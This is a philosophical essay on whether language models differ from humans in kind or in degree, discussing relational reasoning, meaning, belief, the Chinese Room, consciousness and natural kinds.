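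Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that human minds evolved by small steps but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, even preschool children recognise that a bird is related to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs.

Animals seem to pass some tests of this ability. In one, the animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. After seeing the mixed pair EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Baboons and pigeons have learned versions of this task, but Penn and colleagues think the animals do it by measuring how varied the shapes are.

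Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The researchers then cut the displays to two icons, which made little difference to the people. The baboons still did well when the icons were alike, but fell to chance when they differed. The baboons apparently judged how much variety a display had, which entropy measures. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits however many there are, while 16 different icons have log₂ 16 = 4 bits and two different icons have only log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. Most people instead distinguish sharply between no variety and some.

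According to Penn and colleagues, animals cannot separate a role from whoever fills it. Someone who grasps "mother" as a role can work out that a mother's mother is a grandmother, whoever the people are. An animal may recognise mothers by their sex and behaviour, but Penn and colleagues found no evidence that any animal understands how the mother and grandmother relations are connected.

Their disagreement with Darwin is smaller than their title suggests. In a note, they grant that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree and use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between humans and every other living species. Thomas Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), replied that the gap looks like a discontinuity because all our closest relatives have died out. So humans and chimpanzees may differ in kind in the first sense, because chimpanzees lack an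 ability, but only in degree in the second, because a series of extinct ancestors connects them.

Others doubted that the ability comes from the brain alone. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether it comes from the external symbols people learn to use. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might get further in relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. The claim still has supporters. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) cites Penn and colleagues for the view that researchers have observed reasoning by analogy only in humans.

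No chain of ancestors connects humans with machines, so Darwin's argument doesn't apply to them. The argument from roles does apply, because researchers can check whether a machine separates roles from fillers. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this in 11 models with 0.6 billion to about 70 billion weights. They gave each model statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about unstated relations, such as who Carol's grandmother is. Models with more than about ten billion weights answered most kinds of question reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

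Qin and colleagues then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" in the text about Alice, Beth and Carol with those at "Eve" from a second text, in which Eve's mother is Daisy and her daughter is Fiona. The model treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family, as expected if the model stored roles separately from names. If it had stored "has mother Daisy" as a fact about Eve, it should still have named Daisy as her mother.

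Names and roles seem to combine by simple addition:

activations for a name in a role ≈ numbers for the name + numbers for the role

If this is right, subtracting a name's activations in one role from its activations in another cancels the name and leaves only the difference between the roles. Qin and colleagues calculated this difference from two texts. In a third text with different people, they added it to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's, and the model answered as if the two had swapped roles.

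This is very close to the ability that Penn and colleagues consider uniquely human. If it marks a difference in kind, some language models belong in the same group as humans, and chimpanzees don't. Penn and colleagues also doubted that greater brain size or processing capacity alone could produce it. The larger language models had it, and no engineer had built in family roles. But size was not the only factor, because attention gives every transformer a way to connect one piece of information with another.

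The problems in these experiments involved only three people and two stated relations. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) reports that the best current models show a clear limitation as relational complexity increases. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) found that four models solved more kinship problems when the relations were described in ordinary English than when they were replaced with invented words such as "wug" and "nuk". Letting the models reason before they answered often narrowed the gap. Someone with a perfect grasp of roles would do equally well with either wording, but people also reason better about familiar things, so these look like differences of degree between people and models.

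*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) made the stronger claim that the architecture of language models prevents them from cleanly connecting a name such as "Alice" with a role. This argument infers what the models can't do from the operations they perform, and the splicing experiments count against it. Penn and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on anything being simple. It still stands as an account of what separates humans from other animals, but it no longer clearly separates humans from machines.

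### Meaning and intention

A model might work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother without meaning anything by the names. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate the telegraph messages between two islands. It has only ever received expressions, so in their view it has nothing from which to learn what the speakers intend. The octopus cannot help when an islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to use a few sticks in defense.

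Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the islander's question, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they can draw on the large amount people have written about them, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on how good the advice is, because an octopus that happened to send good advice might still have no idea what a bear is.

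*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) offers an argument that does not require the speaker to have had contact with bears.

1. Words used on a particular occasion have a meaning only if someone's intentions give them one.
2. Language models cannot have the intentions required.
3. Therefore their outputs are meaningless.

They support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she has seen the flying animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. Her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently. The intention can be implicit, so Sita doesn't need a theory of meaning. Her thought about the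 animal only has to explain why she says the word.

For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that models divide text into tokens for efficiency, which loses information about which pieces have a meaning. They add that "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. A transformer also cannot determine whether its tokens stand for words or amino acids. They argue that because models learn only to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have must be about which tokens go together.

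The point about "bat" holds only at the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that attention replaces each word's fixed list of numbers with one that depends on the surrounding text, and that a model could not otherwise distinguish a river bank from a financial one. The last point is a version of the inference from simple operations to a simple system, and the comparison with evolution shows that this inference fails.

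Whether models have implicit intentions therefore depends on what happens inside them. In the rhyming experiment, researchers could change Claude's next line by changing its feature for "rabbit". The feature resembles a thought that explains what someone says, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is about rabbits or only about the word "rabbit".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't rely on simplicity. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If they had written the same words, training would plausibly produce exactly the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model responds to statistical patterns that accompany meaning, not to meaning itself. This is their answer to philosophers who compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopier preserves the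 meaning an author gave a book, but they argue that a language model preserves only the patterns.

One good reply is that meaning can depend on history outside the speaker's head. Two identical models could then mean different things because the texts they were trained on came from different communities. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue along these lines, using a case like this one. Lucy has read on an unreliable website that the mathematician Peano proved a theorem that Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this, her claim is false but still about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Language models also get the names they use from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy has to intend, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do. Someone who has heard of Napoleon and gives a pet aardvark that name isn't talking about the emperor when using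 it for the pet.

Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to judge a language model's outputs by whether the model has mental states. A language exists before any particular speaker, and he argues that a system can use words meaningfully by relying on that existing language. He applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory that some people keep a naming practice going while others only use it. In Grindrod's view, a language model can use the practice but can't keep it going. This would leave a difference in kind between models and people, though a much smaller one than the difference between meaning and no meaning.

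Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why chatbots are so useful if their outputs mean nothing. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell an English sentence. A passer-by will read it as if someone had written it. Readers do the same with a chatbot's output, and can learn from it that bats are mammals, even though the meaning comes from the reader.

### Belief and contact with the world

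The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that nothing can have beliefs about the world, in the full sense, unless it can correct them using evidence from the world. A person who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask someone, and change their mind, but a language model on its own can't do either. In Shanahan's view, the model contains the fact about Burundi without believing it, just as an encyclopedia does.

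Part of his argument does rest on simplicity. He argues that a model on its own doesn't really know anything because, fundamentally, it only predicts sequences. Othello-GPT also only predicts sequences, yet it keeps track of a board and uses it. But the condition about evidence doesn't depend on that step. A model with an excellent internal map of Africa would still have no way, by itself, to discover that the map was wrong.

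Shanahan is talking about the model alone. He considers "belief" increasingly appropriate when the model is part of a larger system that consults sources, receives images or controls a robot. Coding tools such as Claude Code run the programs the model writes and return the error messages, so the model can revise them. A model that cannot check anything differs in kind from a person, in the first sense of the phrase. Each tool engineers add makes the difference more like one of degree, though Shanahan stresses that people learned language by living among other speakers in a shared world, which even a robot with a language model has not done.

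Another possible objection is that a prisoner in a sealed cell still believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda after losing every means of checking. Shanahan could reply that the prisoner acquired the belief, and the habit of correcting beliefs, before going to prison. That reply makes the history of the belief important, as well as what the believer can do now.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that no program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the symbols it specifies, and passes back answers that read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks,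 so running the program doesn't make it understand Chinese either.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only a part of the room, as a processor is a part of a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. But this may only mean that his head contains two systems, and that the English-speaking one has no access to what the other understands.

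The room also makes the program seem far simpler than it would have to be. To produce one token, a model with 200 billion weights performs about 400 billion multiplications and additions. At one operation per second, Searle would need nearly 13,000 years for each token. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a system would understand.

Searle relies on the inference from simple operations to the extent that he argues from a man following simple rules to the whole room. But he also gave a version of the argument that doesn't mention simplicity. A program is defined only by the form of its symbols, while thoughts have content. Form alone is not enough for content, so running a program is not enough for thought. This version applies to programs of any complexity. Its weakest step is the claim that form is not enough for content, which the octopus and English\* are also meant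 to support. Critics reply that a running program is more than form, since it is a physical process that the world affects and that can affect the world.

### Consciousness and life

Searle thought that brains produce minds through their biology, as stomachs digest food. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. The comparison works only if consciousness is like wetness. If it is more like calculation, a simulated brain could be conscious, since a simulated calculator actually adds numbers.

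The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued in a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Noema, that consciousness is tied to life. He stresses that intelligence and consciousness are different, so progress in one does not imply progress in the other. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. A program can move from one computer to another unchanged, but a brain's activity alters its cells, and those cells use energy, exchange chemicals and repair themselves as they work.

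Seth is a prominent supporter of the theory that the brain works by prediction, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it to Scott Alexander. Seth thinks the brain's most basic predictions are about the inside of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and that the brain makes them to regulate the body and keep it alive. He thinks emotion and the sense of self grow out of this regulation. A language model predicts text, but it has no body to regulate, and nothing depends on its predictions the way an animal's life depends on the animal's predictions.

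Seth's argument doesn't rest on simplicity either, since a far more complex program on the same chips would fail his condition just as a small one does. He doesn't claim to have proved his view. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present course, but less unlikely if engineers make machines more like living things.

David Chalmers gave one of the best replies to views of this type in 1995. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour, including what they say about their experiences, never changes. If the final silicon brain has no experiences, the person's experiences either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while the person sincerely reported that they were as vivid as before. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that the silicon brain would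 be conscious.

Seth doubts that the surgeons could replace even one neuron with a chip. A neuron affects its neighbours in many ways besides electrical signals, and a chip that reproduced all of them might have to be a living cell. In that case, no series of small steps would lead from a brain to a chip. A supporter of Chalmers would answer that only some of those effects matter to the mind, and nobody knows which ones.

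### How differences of degree become differences in kind

Small changes can add up to a difference in kind. Cooling water from 20°C to 1°C changes little besides its temperature. At 0°C, under normal pressure, it freezes, and its molecules go from the disorder of a liquid to a regular crystal. Cooling one gram of water by one degree removes about 4.2 joules of heat, while freezing it removes about 334 joules without making it any colder.

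Boiling is also an abrupt change, but liquid water can become steam without boiling. If someone compresses water to more than about 218 times atmospheric pressure, heats it beyond 374°C and then lets the pressure fall, it turns into steam gradually. Nobody has found a similarly gradual route between water and ice.

Rules for computing can have thresholds too. A machine with one stack can't compare all three runs in the record of the bicycle wheel. Adding a second stack makes it universal, because the two stacks can act as a tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the machine's current position and the other holding those to the right. A third stack may save time, but it doesn't let the machine compute anything more. A single entry in a cellular automaton's rule table can matter as much as the second stack. Changing Rule 110's entry for 001 gives Rule 108, under which rows typically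 settle into still or blinking patterns.

It is harder to tell whether language models have crossed such thresholds, because an abrupt rise in a score can result from how the test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises only from 0.1% to 11%. At 0.95 it is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that scoring explains why many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

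Grokking is a more interesting case because researchers know the mechanism. The small transformer first relied on memorised sums, then learned to add by rotation. Nanda's team found that the rotation mechanism developed gradually, before the network suddenly began to solve new sums. The two methods differ in kind, although training led from one to the other in small steps.

Rothschild quotes Daniel Dennett's 1996 speculation that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that it is a mistake to call both minds. Rothschild thinks the success of language models supports the idea that language transforms a cognitive system. If so, a chatbot shares something with people that no chimpanzee has, even though chimpanzees share people's hunger, senses and most of their brain structure.

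### Whether kinds depend on the level of description

Ice and water are the same substance to a chemist but different in kind to someone who wants to cross a lake in winter. A system's complexity depends on the level of description, and it may seem that whether two things differ in kind does too. If so, anyone could make humans and machines differ in kind, or only in degree, by choosing a suitable level.

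Realists about kinds reply that people choose the level of description but not what they find there. Describing a lake differently does not change the temperature at which it freezes. The ice crystal also exists at the level of molecules, as a regular arrangement that anyone who knew the molecules' positions could detect.

We can also correct a classification by studying the things it groups together. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the stone called jade was two minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite. Carvers had good reasons to treat them as one, since both are tough and take a fine polish, but calling both jade did not make the chemistry of one a guide to the chemistry of the other.

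The philosopher Richard Boyd explained natural kinds as groups of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. On this account, an animal can belong to several kinds. Someone who studies how mammals feed their young would group whales with bats, while someone who studies how large bodies move through water would group them with sharks. Both groupings are real because each supports predictions that the other doesn't.

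In people, fluent speech reliably comes with intentions, beliefs, a body and experiences, so when we hear a stranger talk, we can expect the rest. A language model has the speech without the body, and calling it a speaker or a thinker doesn't give it intentions, beliefs or experiences. Whether it has them depends on why these traits occur together in people. If reasoning about roles needs only a way to store roles separately from names, a system without a body can do it, as the models that Qin and colleagues studied seem to. But if experience needs a metabolism, as Seth suspects, fluent speech from a chip is not evidence of experience.
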